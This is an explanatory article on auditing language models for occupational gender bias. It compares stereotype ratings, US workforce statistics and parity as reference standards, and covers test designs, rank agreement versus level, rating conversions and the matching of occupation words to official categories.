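# Stereotype ratings or workforce statistics: what to compare language models with when testing for occupational gender bias

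## What a gender-bias audit compares a model with

Occupational gender bias in a language model is a tendency to connect particular jobs with women or with men when the request gives no reason to. Language models learn from very large collections of human writing, which reflect much of what people believe about who does which job. To audit a model for this bias, researchers give it one kind of request many times and count how often it treats the person in each occupation as a woman or a man. They then compare the counts with an outside source, usually either a survey of what people think about occupations or official figures on who works in them. The two sources often agree in direction, but they measure different things, so the choice between them can change the verdict on the same outputs.

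In *Who Should Be Generated?*, for example, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) had six leading models each invent a chief executive in the United States 30 times. The study's prompts specify a job and country but leave the character's gender to the model. Women made up between 77% and 100% of the chief executives, depending on the model.

An auditor cannot tell from the outputs alone whether these results show bias, or in which direction. In 2025 women held 33.0% of chief executive jobs in the United States, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), and made up 49.8% of the country's residents. Equal shares would mean 50%. Every model's share of women was above all three figures. Even the model with the fewest women was 44 percentage points above the workforce figure and 27 above equal shares. Someone who worries that models picture every boss as a man could count this as a success,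 while someone who wants invented characters to resemble the labor market would count it as a failure. It is also possible to hold that fictional executives need not match any percentage. The choice of comparison would matter for a less lopsided model too, since one that wrote 40% women would be above the workforce figure but below equal shares.

The actual share of women among chief executives depends on which chief executives are counted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figure covers about 1.8 million people, far more than the heads of famous corporations. Fortune (2025) counted 52 women leading companies in the Fortune 500, its list of the largest US firms, or about 10%. The BLS figure also changes over time, and was 27.9% in 2015 (BLS, *39 percent of managers in 2015 were women*).

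### Beliefs, headcounts and equal shares

An occupational gender stereotype is a shared belief that the people in an occupation are typically women or typically men. People can share this belief whether it is accurate or badly wrong about the actual workers.

A stereotype rating measures how strongly people associate an occupation with men or women. Researchers ask survey participants how masculine or feminine the occupation is, often on a scale from 1 to 7, or what percentage of its workers are women, and then average the answers. When the question asks for a percentage, the average is the occupation's perceived share of women.

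The workforce share is the percentage of an occupation's workers who are women (or men), according to official statistics. Most English-language audits take it from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly table of employment by detailed occupation and sex. In the 2025 table, women are 47.1% of all workers, 8.5% of construction managers and 79.6% of human resources managers.

Parity is a target of equal shares for women and men in every occupation, regardless of what people believe about the job or who does it now. An audit can use people's beliefs, current workforce shares or parity as its reference standard, meaning whatever it compares a system's output with. It can also use the make-up of the resident population, which for gender is very close to parity.

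Workforce shares and stereotype ratings vary by occupation, while parity and the population share are the same for every occupation. Zheng and colleagues consider a model that makes all its nurses and all its engineers women. Both groups of characters are equally far from the share of women in the resident population. But the nurses are close to the share of women in their workforce and the engineers are far from the share in theirs, even though the model treated both occupations the same way.

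Auditors sometimes use workforce statistics as a proxy for stereotypes. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), an audit of 22 models, groups 40 occupations using BLS data and then describes the groups in terms of gender stereotype. This is harmless only to the extent that people's beliefs about those occupations match the employment figures, which an auditor would have to check.

### Two ways to draw out a gender

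Audits commonly use one of two kinds of test. In the first, the researchers supply a pronoun and the model has to attach it to one of two workers. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, gave models the sentence "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. Grammar allows either answer. A model might pick the nurse because it associates nurses with women, because a doctor is more likely to chase up a nurse than the reverse, or because the nurse comes second. To separate these explanations, the researchers wrote every sentence in four versions, swapping the positions of the two workers and swapping "she" for "he". A model that always chooses the grammatical subject will answer "doctor" whenever the doctor comes first, whatever the pronoun. One that goes by the hierarchy will answer "nurse" all four times. A model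 that relies on gender associations would answer "nurse" to both versions with "she" and "doctor" to both versions with "he". The researchers built 15 such sets, 60 sentences in all, and gave each sentence to four models three times.

Kotek and colleagues designed their test differently from WinoBias, an older and widely used set of pronoun sentences whose creators chose occupations using labor statistics. In WinoBias, common sense or grammar favors one reading, so a model can be right or wrong. Kotek and colleagues wanted sentences with no correct choice between the two workers, and they suspected that newer models' training data already included the WinoBias sentences. They chose occupations from earlier surveys in which people judged how male or female each occupation is, because they reasoned that text written by people should reflect people's perceptions more closely than it reflects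 official statistics.

The second kind of test supplies no pronoun and asks for a story, as an ordinary user might. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models to write the opening and setting of a story and give the full name of its main character, a worker in a stated occupation. They did this 75 times for each of 106 occupations, using a new session each time so that one story could not influence the next. A program then inferred the character's gender from the name; it was 98.77% accurate in a manual check of 3,000 stories. The researchers objected that more tightly scripted tests confine the model to a few situations and may reveal their purpose, which could lead a model to adapt its answers.

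Inferring a character's gender from a story still takes some care. Chen and colleagues avoided pronouns because a story may have several characters or a narrator who says "I". Zheng and colleagues, whose chief executive example comes from a test of this second kind, instead barred their extraction program from using names. The program had to find explicit evidence about the main character, such as a pronoun or a word like "mother".

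### Diagnostic use and target use

After collecting a model's outputs, an auditor can use a reference standard in either of two ways. In diagnostic use, the auditor checks whether the genders the model associates with different jobs resemble what people believe or actual employment. In target use, the standard defines what the output ought to be, and the auditor counts distance from it as a fault.

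Zheng and colleagues call any distribution that an auditor compares with the outputs a "comparator". It becomes a "target" only when someone adopts it as the standard for a declared use, and they argue that workforce figures need a separate defense before anyone uses them as a target. Research on fairness testing makes a related distinction between describing and prescribing. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), which reviews 37 papers with fairness benchmarks for language models, separates descriptive benchmarks from normative ones. It notes that its own descriptive benchmarks are hard to dispute, while people with other values may want other answers on the normative ones. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) gives a model the same scenario under a descriptive and a normative framing and measures how much its treatment of two matched candidates changes. Both papers apply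 the distinction to the question the model has to answer. In occupational audits it applies to the comparator, and the same comparator can be used to describe or to prescribe, well or badly.

Women make up 8.5% of construction managers. Suppose that survey participants estimate 3%, and that a model makes the construction manager a woman in 3 out of every 100 stories (both numbers are invented). The survey figure is useful for diagnosis because the match suggests that the model has picked up what people believe about the job. It would be a bad target, though, because a model would get the best score by repeating the participants' mistake.

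The workforce share is a more plausible target here, at least for some purposes. A company that needs artificial personnel records to test its payroll software would probably want 8 or 9 women in every 100, while a publisher of schoolbooks might prefer 50. Kotek and colleagues argue more generally that how to represent social categories depends in part on what the model is for.

The test by Kotek and colleagues shows that a standard can be useful for diagnosis even when no percentage would be a sensible target. The sentence about the doctor and the nurse is ambiguous, and the model ought to say so. When models pick one worker anyway, Kotek and colleagues compare their choices with both stereotype ratings and BLS figures to see which the choices resemble.

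### Rank agreement and level

A match on a single occupation is weak evidence because it could easily be a coincidence. Audits therefore compare whole lists of occupations, which they can do in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Rank agreement is how similarly two lists order the occupations from most female to most male. Kotek and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both measure it with Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs of occupations that the two lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed orders, and near 0 for unrelated orders.

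Level is the overall proportion of women or men in the output, regardless of the order of the occupations. Chen and colleagues compare levels by subtracting the standard's share of men from the model's share in each occupation and averaging the differences. A negative result means the model's share of men is lower on average than the standard's. Using women's shares instead reverses the sign.

The figures below are made up. They give the percentage of women in four occupations according to some standard and in stories written by three imaginary models.

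| | Standard | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90 | 100 | 40 | 99 |
| Teacher | 75 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| Lawyer | 40 | 80 | 90 | 20 |
| Carpenter | 5 | 45 | 75 | 1 |
| Average share of women | 52.5 | 80 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Kendall's tau with the standard | – | 1 | −0.33 | 1 |

Model A writes far more women than the standard contains but ranks the occupations in exactly the same order. An auditor who looked only at the level would conclude that the model departs from the standard, while one who looked only at tau would see perfect agreement. Model B has the right level but a scrambled order. Model C matches the standard on both level and order but exaggerates the differences between occupations, making the female ones more female and the male ones more male. To detect this, an auditor has to compare the occupations individually, for instance by plotting the model's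 figures against the standard's, as Kotek and colleagues do.

The kind of test determines whether an audit can measure the overall balance of women and men or only which jobs the model gives to women. In the pronoun test, half of the sentences contain "she" and half contain "he", so the researchers fix the balance in advance and the model's answers affect only which jobs the women get. A story test fixes neither, so it is better for measuring the overall balance.

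The choice of standard also limits which comparisons are possible. Parity assigns 50% to every occupation, so it does not rank them from most female to most male. An audit can measure how far a model is from parity, but rank agreement with parity is undefined. Stereotype ratings do rank occupations, but comparing levels requires converting the ratings to percentages. Chen and colleagues use ratings from 1 (no association with men) to 7 (complete association with men). They subtract 1 from the rating and divide by 6, so a rating of 4 becomes 50% male. Any comparison of levels with the ratings depends on that conversion, and in particular on the assumption that people who choose the middle of the scale mean an even split. Rank agreement does not depend on it, because the conversion does not change the order of the occupations.

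## What people's ratings of occupations measure

Researchers have asked people how masculine or feminine occupations are since E. H. Shinar's *Sexual stereotypes of occupations* (1975). Shinar's participants rated 129 occupations as masculine, feminine or neutral, and their ratings placed the occupations along a continuum. In *Perceptions now and then of occupational sex typing* (1993), Beggs and Doolittle found a similar continuum when they asked 72 men and 70 women at college to rate the same occupations.

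Later researchers have changed the question, the scale and the kind of people asked. These changes seem to have little effect on which occupations are rated as more female than others, but they can greatly alter the percentages that an auditor takes from the ratings.

### Ratings collected for reading experiments

The ratings that Kotek et al. and Chen et al. compared with language models come from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. In *Comprehending Pronouns* (2003), Kennison and Trofe wanted to know whether readers use gender stereotypes to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They needed words that people strongly associate with one gender, so they had 80 English speakers rate 405 nouns and noun compounds. Participants estimated how likely each word was to refer to a woman, a man or both, on a seven-point scale from "mostly female" to "mostly male". The researchers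 stressed that they wanted people's own opinions. Reversing the scale for some participants made no apparent difference.

The researchers used the results to pick 32 strongly male words and 32 strongly female ones for a reading experiment. Participants read pairs of sentences in which the first sentence's subject was a word such as "executive" or "secretary" and the second's was "he" or "she". They read the two stretches of text just after the pronoun more slowly when the pronoun clashed with the stereotype.

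This is good evidence that the ratings capture something people use. The readers in the experiment were only trying to follow the sentences, yet other people's ratings predicted where they would slow down. But all 64 words came from the two ends of the list, so an auditor can't learn from the experiment whether the difference between a rating of 4.5 and one of 5 means anything.

Other teams collected their own ratings, usually to prepare for a single experiment, and each chose its own scale. One used an 11-point scale with English speakers, from "strongly male" to "strongly female", while another used a seven-point scale with Finnish speakers, from "extremely masculine" to "extremely feminine". Misersky, Gygax and colleagues argued in *Norms on the gender perception of role nouns* (2013) that these differences made results hard to compare. They built a web questionnaire and used the same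 procedure in seven languages.

The English list has 422 role names, most of them occupations, though it also includes babies, cat owners and chocolate lovers. 281 students at the University of Sussex each rated half of the list. They estimated the proportion of women in each group by choosing one of 11 points, which ran from no women at one end to only women at the other in steps of 10 percentage points. The instructions told them to estimate the actual proportions, not what they thought the proportions ought to be.

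The average answer is therefore a perceived share, which an auditor can compare directly with a model's percentages. Across the whole English list, the average was 44% women.

Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015), in *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, explain why psycholinguists ask people to estimate the proportions of men and women in occupations. Their experiments test whether a reader will infer, for example, that an engineer is a man. That inference depends on what the reader believes about engineers, so the researchers ask people similar to their readers what they believe. The true proportion can affect the inference only through those beliefs. Kotek and colleagues made a similar argument about language models, in which the relevant beliefs are those of the people who wrote the training text.

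### How masculine, how many women, and who ought to do it

Researchers use the word "stereotype" for answers to different questions, such as how masculine a job seems, what share of its holders are women, or who ought to do it. One person could consider nursing feminine because it involves caring for people, estimate that 85% of nurses are women, and think that far more men should take it up.

Some studies, including the GIFI audit, apply the word "stereotype" to workforce shares without collecting people's ratings. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of students who write with a language model, labels an occupation "female-stereotype" if BLS figures show that at least 60% of its workers are women.

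Researchers can test whether the first two questions give different answers. Vestewig and Stericker (1978), in *A caveat on the use of rating scales*, compared four scales on 60 occupations. One ran from feminine to masculine. Another measured only femininity and a third only masculinity, so a rater could mark the same job high on both or low on both. On the fourth, raters gave the percentage of each sex in the occupation. All four scales correlated highly for both male and female raters, and the two sexes also agreed on how the occupations ranked.

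For an auditor who wants to measure rank agreement, it shouldn't matter much which kind of survey the ratings come from, because a list of occupations ordered by masculinity will look much like one ordered by perceived share. The kind of survey could matter more for percentages, because two sets of answers can correlate perfectly even if one spreads the occupations much further apart, as when Model C exaggerated the standard in the earlier table.

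Vestewig and Stericker took the high correlations as a warning that rating scales may give misleading results about masculinity and femininity. Their raters treated the two as opposites when judging occupations, although in personality tests they are not opposite ends of one scale. This matters to someone who studies masculinity and femininity, but much less to an auditor who only wants to know whether people expect a plumber to be a man.

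Even when correlations are high, raters may not be thinking of proportions when they call a job masculine. Farkas and Németh (2020) ran a survey in Hungary for *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, which tests how Google Translate chooses between "he" and "she" when it translates Hungarian's genderless pronoun. Respondents rated occupations from "very masculine" to "very feminine" and then explained their ratings. Only 20% said they had based them on the proportion of men and women in the job, while more than three quarters cited qualities they associated with it, such as the physical abilities it requires.

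Both findings can be true. Someone who thinks of roofing as masculine because it is heavy work probably also believes that most roofers are men, and will put roofers near the same end of either scale. But a masculinity rating and a perceived share may well diverge for jobs where the type of work and the gender of the workers suggest different answers, such as physically demanding work that many women do. An auditor who has only one of these measures should not infer the other from it.

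None of these surveys asked who ought to do a job. That question wasn't among the four scales that Vestewig and Stericker compared, and Misersky and colleagues told their raters to keep it out of their answers. Yet beliefs about who ought to do a job are a large part of what makes stereotypes harmful. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi (2019), in *Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?*, write that gendered stereotypes "go beyond description to prescription", meaning that they also prescribe what work people can and cannot do. A rating of 6.8 for carpenters shows that people expect a carpenter to be a man, but not whether they would mind if the carpenter were a woman. A model whose stories match such ratings has reproduced an expectation, but the match is no evidence that the model would advise a girl against carpentry.

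### From a seven-point rating to a percentage

As a formula, Chen and colleagues' conversion of Kennison and Trofe's ratings is

male share = (rating − 1) / 6 × 100%

For example, an occupation with an average rating of 5.5 counts as 75% male (4.5 / 6). Each step on the scale equals 16.7 percentage points.

The formula treats a rating of 7 as 100% male and a rating of 1 as 0% male. But on Kennison and Trofe's scale, 7 meant "mostly male" and 1 meant "mostly female". Someone who believes that nine out of ten carpenters are men could reasonably choose 7, and the formula would convert that answer into a belief that all carpenters are men.

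If every rater used 1 to mean 10% male and 7 to mean 90% male, with equal steps in between, a rating of 7 would be 10 points too high after conversion, and a rating of 5.5 would mean 70% male instead of 75%. The error is much smaller near the middle of the scale. The median occupation in Chen and colleagues' converted ratings is 56.5% male, and it would be about 55% under this alternative reading. A mistake about the ends of the scale could therefore invalidate a claim about carpenters or secretaries but have little effect on a claim about the overall level.

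The middle of the scale is harder to interpret. Kennison and Trofe's participants could judge that a word referred to "both" women and men, and 4 is the natural rating for such a word. Some people may have chosen 4 for any job that both sexes commonly do, including jobs they believed to be 60% or 65% male. The formula converts all of these ratings to 50%. If most of these jobs lean male, the converted ratings understate the overall share of men, and a comparison of levels will be off by that amount.

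Converting the ratings also means assuming that the steps are equal, so that moving from 4 to 5 means the same change in belief as moving from 6 to 7. Kotek and colleagues did not convert the ratings, but they made a similar assumption when they plotted them against the models' choices and expected a model that followed the ratings to produce a straight line.

Farkas and Németh converted their Hungarian ratings differently, which shows how much the formula can matter. Their six-point scale had no neutral midpoint. They weighted "very" answers at 2.5, plain "masculine" and "feminine" answers at 1.5, and "somewhat" answers at 0.5. An occupation's masculinity score is the total weight of its masculine answers divided by the total weight of all its answers.

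For "carpenter", 170 raters chose "very masculine", 12 chose "masculine" and 7 chose "somewhat masculine", while 3 chose "somewhat feminine" and 4 chose "feminine". When the answers are weighted by strength, the masculine ones add up to 446.5 out of a total of 454, which gives a score of 98%. Chen and colleagues' formula, which puts equal steps between the answers, would give 95%. The gap can be far larger for jobs with milder ratings. The other three rows of this table are invented.

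| Answers on the six-point scale | Male share with equal steps | Farkas and Németh's score |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter (actual answers) | 95% | 98% |
| Everyone chooses "masculine" | 80% | 100% |
| Everyone chooses "somewhat masculine" | 60% | 100% |
| Half choose "very masculine", half "somewhat feminine" | 70% | 83% |

If everyone considers a job somewhat masculine, scoring the ratings in equal steps makes it 60% male, while Farkas and Németh's score makes it entirely male. This is because equal steps measure how strong opinion is on average, and their score measures how one-sided it is. The two methods can also rank occupations differently. Under Farkas and Németh's score, a job that everyone finds somewhat masculine ranks as more male than carpentry.

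This did little harm for their purpose. Google Translate gave one pronoun per sentence, so it mattered most whether a job fell on the masculine or the feminine side of 50%, and both formulas always put a job on the same side. An audit that compares a model's figure of 40% women with a converted rating of 25% depends on the exact converted value, so it should at least report whether another reasonable conversion would change its conclusion.

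### Who the raters were

Asking for percentages directly, as Misersky and colleagues did, avoids the conversion, but the raters' own habits still affect the results. Garnham and colleagues looked at 290 of the English role names and found that the average estimates ran only from 15% to 84% women. They suggest that people may avoid 0% and 100% when they know that a few women or men do the job, and on a scale with steps of 10 points the next choice is 10% or 90%. Averaging narrows the range further. If nine of ten raters answer 0% women and the tenth answers 50%, the average is 5%.

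Garnham and colleagues also suspect that some raters avoided extreme answers in order to look open-minded. The instructions told participants to set aside their views on equality, but nobody can check how far they did. If raters did hold back, the published ratings are milder than people's real expectations. A model that had learned those expectations accurately would then seem more stereotyped than the ratings, and an auditor might wrongly report that it amplifies stereotypes.

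The direction of the scale had a small effect too. The Sussex students estimated 45% women on average when the all-women end was on the left and 43% when it was on the right. The ranking of the roles barely changed. Across all the languages, the ratings from the two versions correlated at 0.99.

A rating near the middle may mean that everyone thinks the job is evenly split, or that half of the raters think it is mostly women and half think it is mostly men. The standard deviations that Misersky and colleagues published for each role help to distinguish these cases. Some raters may also have chosen the middle because they had no idea. The list includes acupuncturists and auctioneers, and few 20-year-olds can have met many of either. Garnham and colleagues point out that nobody had measured how familiar the raters were with each role. The raters also saw only the name of the role, without a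 definition, so each had to decide what sort of "manager" to imagine.

Nearly all of these raters were students. In the Sussex group, 238 of the 281 were women, the average age was 20, and they took part for course credit. Misersky and colleagues excluded 126 people from their full sample because they were not students. A later study with the same main title, *Norms on the Gender Perception of Role Nouns*, extended the list to Chinese, Finnish and Russian, again with students. The Hungarian survey by Farkas and Németh instead used 1,000 respondents who represented the country's adult population, and about 200 of them rated each occupation.

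The shortage of men at Sussex probably had little effect on the ratings, since men and women there gave the same average of 44%. Nationality does not seem to change the order of the occupations much either, as the correlations between the seven languages ranged from 0.86 to 0.96. But the raters were all European students, and their parents might have answered differently.

The rater's gender may matter more when people rate how masculine a job is than when they estimate the percentages of men and women in it. Beggs and Doolittle found that women tended to see jobs as more neutral than men did. *Effects of demographic, experiential, and attitudinal factors on occupational sex stereotypes*, a study of 366 college students, found that raters' gender and their attitudes to women managers both predicted their ratings. Perhaps people express an attitude when they rate masculinity, whereas a question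 about percentages has a right answer. The evidence is too limited to settle this, because the surveys were some twenty years apart and the Sussex one included only 42 men.

A further mismatch in audits of language models is that the people who wrote the training text are not the people who filled in the questionnaires. Kotek and colleagues describe the writers as disproportionately well-off white men from North America. If such men see jobs as less neutral than young women at a British university do, a model could reproduce its training text's associations exactly and still differ from the ratings in level. Both groups probably rank the occupations in much the same order, which is another reason to trust rank agreement more than a comparison of levels.

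### Do language-technology papers use the 1975 ratings?

Papers on bias in language technology sometimes cite Shinar without testing systems against Shinar's ratings. Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi, for example, cite the study only as early evidence that people see occupations as masculine or feminine. They chose 20 professions using US workforce figures for 2018 and more recent research, and tested whether software that detects positive or negative feeling in a sentence scores "this girl is a pilot" differently from "this boy is a pilot".

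Farkas and Németh based their questionnaire on Shinar's study, but they collected new answers because they wanted Hungarian opinions and knew of no recent representative survey in Hungary or the United States. Kotek and colleagues used Kennison and Trofe's ratings, as did Chen and colleagues. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), Nikhil Garg and colleagues studied the numerical representations of words that software learns from large bodies of text, and took their occupation scores from a 2016 paper on the same kind of software.

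One paper, *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (2019), does use ratings from 1975, though not Shinar's. It describes a statistical model that finds which words writers apply to men and which to women. To check the model, the researchers compared its output with Williams and Bennett's 1975 list of 63 adjectives for describing people that are associated with one gender, and found a correlation of 0.59. The list contains no ratings of occupations.

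## What workforce statistics measure

A workforce share is based on a count of workers rather than opinions about an occupation, but it depends on who counts as a worker and how statisticians sort jobs into categories. An auditor must also decide which official category matches a word like "cleaner", and that choice alone can change the figure by 50 percentage points.

### How the US figures are made

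The BLS table of employment by detailed occupation and sex comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that the Census Bureau conducts for the BLS. Interviewers ask what work the members of each household do, and coders assign the answers to official occupation categories. The figures are therefore based on what people say about their own jobs or those of the people they live with, not on employers' records.

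Anyone aged 16 or over who did at least an hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed. So do people who were temporarily away from a job, the self-employed, and people who work enough unpaid hours in a family business. Someone with two jobs is counted only in their main one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put total employment in 2025 at 163.5 million, including 28.6 million part-time workers, who count as much as full-time workers in the percentages. The survey covers only civilians who live outside institutions such as prisons, so it has no figures to compare with a model's stories about soldiers.

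The published percentages are annual averages. The 2025 averages cover only 11 months, because a government shutdown stopped the survey in October, and the BLS warns that they are not strictly comparable with those of other years.

The BLS publishes no percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, because the survey reaches too few of them. In the 2025 table, statisticians (50,000 workers) have a figure, 32.8% women, while environmental engineers (49,000) have only a dash. The rule excludes many jobs that auditors might want to test, including actors, athletes, economists, mathematicians, fashion designers and air traffic controllers. An occupation can also lose its percentage when its count falls below 50,000. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026), an audit of image generators, uses a 2023 figure of 65% women for florists. The 2025 table lists 49,000 floral designers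 and gives no percentage for them.

Figures for occupations not far above the limit are still imprecise. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, women were 0.0% of the 121,000 brickmasons, blockmasons and stonemasons in 2025, and 100.0% of the 113,000 skincare specialists. Some women do work as bricklayers and some men as skincare specialists, but the survey's sample didn't include any. If a model makes 3% of its bricklayers women, an auditor can't conclude that this exceeds the true share.

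### How employment figures became the usual standard

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) was an early and influential paper to use these figures. It examined word embeddings, the same kind of numerical word representations that Garg and colleagues used. For 50 occupations, it measured whether the occupation's name lay closer to female or male words, and found a correlation of 0.90 between the results and the percentage of women in each job. This use was diagnostic, because the employment figures helped to show that software had picked up a fact about the world from text alone.

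In 2018, two teams used employment figures to build tests for coreference systems, which work out who or what a pronoun refers to. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, which uses 40 occupations and the percentage of women in each from 2017 BLS data, ranging from carpenters (2%) to secretaries (95%). An occupation counted as stereotypically female if most of its workers were women, and as stereotypically male otherwise. Each group had 20 occupations, with salespeople (48% women) just inside the male group and editors (52%) just inside the female one.

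Each WinoBias sentence mentions people in two occupations and contains a pronoun that refers to one of them. In the first of two templates, a sentence might read "The lawyer hired the assistant because she needed help with a case." A reader has to know why people hire assistants to tell that "she" is the lawyer. In the second, grammar alone is enough to identify the person, as in "The assistant met the lawyer and then thanked her for the advice." Every sentence has one version with a male pronoun and one with a female pronoun, for a total of 3,160 sentences, half for developing systems and half for the final test.

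In the WinoBias list, 35% of lawyers were women, so the "he" version of the first sentence is "pro-stereotypical" and the "she" version is "anti-stereotypical". A system passes if it is equally accurate on both kinds of sentence. On sentences of the first type, the best system of the time scored 76.0 out of 100 on pro-stereotypical versions and 49.4 on anti-stereotypical ones. The gap was smaller on sentences where grammar helps, with scores of 88.7 and 75.2. Zhao and colleagues note that failing the test demonstrates bias, but a system that passes may still be biased.

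WinoBias uses the workforce figures only to sort occupations into two groups. It does not test whether a system makes 35% of lawyers women, so an error in a percentage matters only if it moves an occupation across the 50% line. Some of the percentages are puzzling. The list gives 27% women for "chief" and 39% for "CEO", although Bureau of Labor Statistics data have a single row for chief executives, with 27.6% women in 2019. The 39% probably comes from another row, but both words are still in the male group.

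Rudinger and colleagues published the other test, Winogender, in a 2018 paper with the same main title. It covers 60 occupations. Each sentence contains an occupation, another participant such as a customer or patient, and a pronoun that refers to one of the two. The researchers wrote two sentence frames per occupation, filled each with "he", "she" and "they", and repeated every sentence with "someone" in place of the other participant, for a total of 720 sentences.

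"Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution," which introduced the Winogender test, kept the percentage of women in each occupation instead of reducing it to two labels. It compared three systems' preferences with these BLS percentages and with how often text refers to people in each occupation as women. Women were 38.5% of managers in the workforce but only about 5% of managers mentioned in text, and the systems treated no managers as women. The systems therefore look heavily biased when compared with the workforce, but only slightly more skewed than the text they had learned from.

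Later auditors have reused the WinoBias list for quite different tests. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) showed photographs of men and women to 22 models that accept images, and asked whether each person would be well suited to each of the 40 occupations. It then calculated how closely the models' preferences followed the order of the occupations by women's share. This test needs the occupations to be in the correct order, not just on the correct side of 50%, so matching words to official categories matters much more than it did in WinoBias.

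### From an everyday word to an official category

An auditor first looks for a row with the same name as the occupation in the prompt. Carpenters, lawyers and bakers each have their own row.

Workforce tables sometimes combine two occupations in one row. Accountants and auditors share a row, which was 59.1% women in 2025, so a bias test that includes both words has to use the same percentage for each. If a model portrays accountants as women more often than auditors, the table cannot show whether the same difference exists in the workforce. The two words also count as two data points in a correlation, although they rest on one measurement.

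Often, several rows fit the word. Official statistics separate "janitors and building cleaners" from "maids and housekeeping cleaners", and a person who hears "cleaner" might think of either. An auditor who wants to include both should weight them by size. In 2025 there were 2,341,000 janitors and building cleaners, 36.2% of them women, and 1,392,000 maids and housekeeping cleaners, 86.4% of them women:

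(2,341 × 36.2% + 1,392 × 86.4%) / (2,341 + 1,392) = 2,050 / 3,733 = 54.9%

A simple average of the two percentages would be 61.3%, which is too high because it gives the smaller group as much weight as the larger one.

The weighted average is calculated correctly, but it may not be a sensible standard. If a model uses "cleaner" to mean a janitor and makes 36% of its cleaners women, it matches the figure for janitors exactly, yet its share of women appears 19 points too low when compared with the average. The average would suit a model that uses "cleaner" for both jobs in proportion to the number of people in each, but an auditor has no particular reason to expect that.

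Gupta and Brown also pooled the two rows but got 46%, a figure they warn readers to treat with caution. One reason for caution is that they put janitors at about 29% women, while the study of image-reading models took 38.7% from the same 2023 table. At least one of these must be wrong, and the higher figure is closer to the one for 2025. The discrepancy doesn't affect Gupta and Brown's finding, because the image generators they tested depicted only 8% to 20% of cleaners as women, which is below every candidate figure.

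In the study of image-reading models, the choice did affect the interpretation. The researchers matched "cleaner" to maids alone, at 88.4% women. The models associated cleaners with men, which the researchers call the most noteworthy exception to a general pattern of models reproducing real imbalances. If they had matched the word to janitors, the result would not have been an exception. They matched "housekeeper" to the whole category of building and grounds cleaning and maintenance, which includes landscapers and is 42.1% women. WinoBias uses 89% for the same word. "Housekeeper" ranked 23rd when the 40 occupations were ordered from most to least female, but would have tied for fourth with the maids' figure.

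A broad category can also hide large differences between occupations. Gupta and Brown matched "scientist" to life, physical and social science occupations, which were 48% women in 2023. They point out that physicists are about 20% women, biologists about 50% and psychologists about 75%, so the right figure depends on what kind of scientist the image shows. The category also includes people who aren't scientists. In 2025, about 35% of its workers were technicians, research assistants or workplace safety specialists. An auditor who wants to count only natural scientists could pool the five natural science rows that have published percentages, which gives 43.8% women, compared with 49.4% for the whole category. Physicists would still be missing, because the table lists them with astronomers in a group of only 24,000 workers, too few for a published percentage.

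Some occupation words, such as "supervisor", have no row of their own in the workforce statistics. For that word, the study of image-reading models pooled 15 rows for supervisors of particular kinds of workers and got 38.6% women. For "sheriff", it used police officers and their supervisors. For "laborer", it used everyone who works in agriculture, construction, manufacturing, transportation and utilities, including office staff, and got 22.6%, compared with 4% in WinoBias. For "analyst", it combined management and financial analysts with "news analysts, reporters, and journalists" because the titles share the word.

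The table below shows how much room an auditor has for judgement. For each word, it takes the rows an auditor could reasonably consider and gives those with the lowest and highest published shares of women in 2025.

| Word in the prompt | Lowest share of women | Highest share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | Janitors and building cleaners, 36.2% | Maids and housekeeping cleaners, 86.4% |
| Designer | Other designers, 45.6% | Interior designers, 82.8% |
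| Scientist | Chemists and materials scientists, 31.1% | Other psychologists, 71.3% |
| Supervisor | Firefighting supervisors, 1.3% | Office support supervisors, 68.6% |
| Teacher | Postsecondary teachers, 52.3% | Preschool and kindergarten teachers, 97.1% |

Auditors can avoid much of this by choosing rows from the table first and then writing prompts that fit them, such as "janitor" or "kindergarten teacher". If they need an ambiguous word, they can report the result for each reasonable match. A conclusion that holds for every match, like the one about cleaners in generated images, doesn't depend on how the auditor reads the word.

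### When a majority becomes a "stereotype"

Many audits use the percentages to label occupations by gender, but with different thresholds. WinoBias used a simple majority, *Contaminated Collaboration* required 60% women, and others have required 70%. On the 2025 figures, a simple majority would label accountants (59.1%), bakers (62.5%), waiters (69.8%) and flight attendants (74.1%) as female. The 60% threshold excludes accountants, and the 70% threshold also excludes bakers and, by 0.2 percentage points, waiters. Ordinary sampling error could put waiters back above 70% the following year.

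All these rules assume that people stereotype an occupation as female once women's share of it passes a certain point. This is very likely true of preschool teachers, 97.1% of whom are women, but much less certain for bakers. If most people picture a baker as a man, a model that writes mostly male bakers is following the stereotype, but an audit with a 60% cut-off would record it as going against the stereotype.

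A stricter cut-off makes such reversals less likely, but it also removes the occupations in the middle, where the gender people associate with a job can most easily differ from the gender of most of its workers. It would be hard to tell from an audit limited to preschool teachers and carpenters whether a model follows stereotypes or the workforce, since both predict the same answer.

Auditors can also label occupations by their own sense of history. Gupta and Brown divide 20 occupations into historically male and historically female ones. They put "scientist" in the male group and "cleaner" in the female group, although their own workforce figures show a higher share of women among scientists (48%) than among cleaners (46%). This raises one of their main figures, the 57.6% of images for historically female occupations that show men, because the images of cleaners were among the most male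 in that group. Without cleaners, the figure would be between 54% and 55%, so the finding still holds but is somewhat weaker.

### Which country's workers

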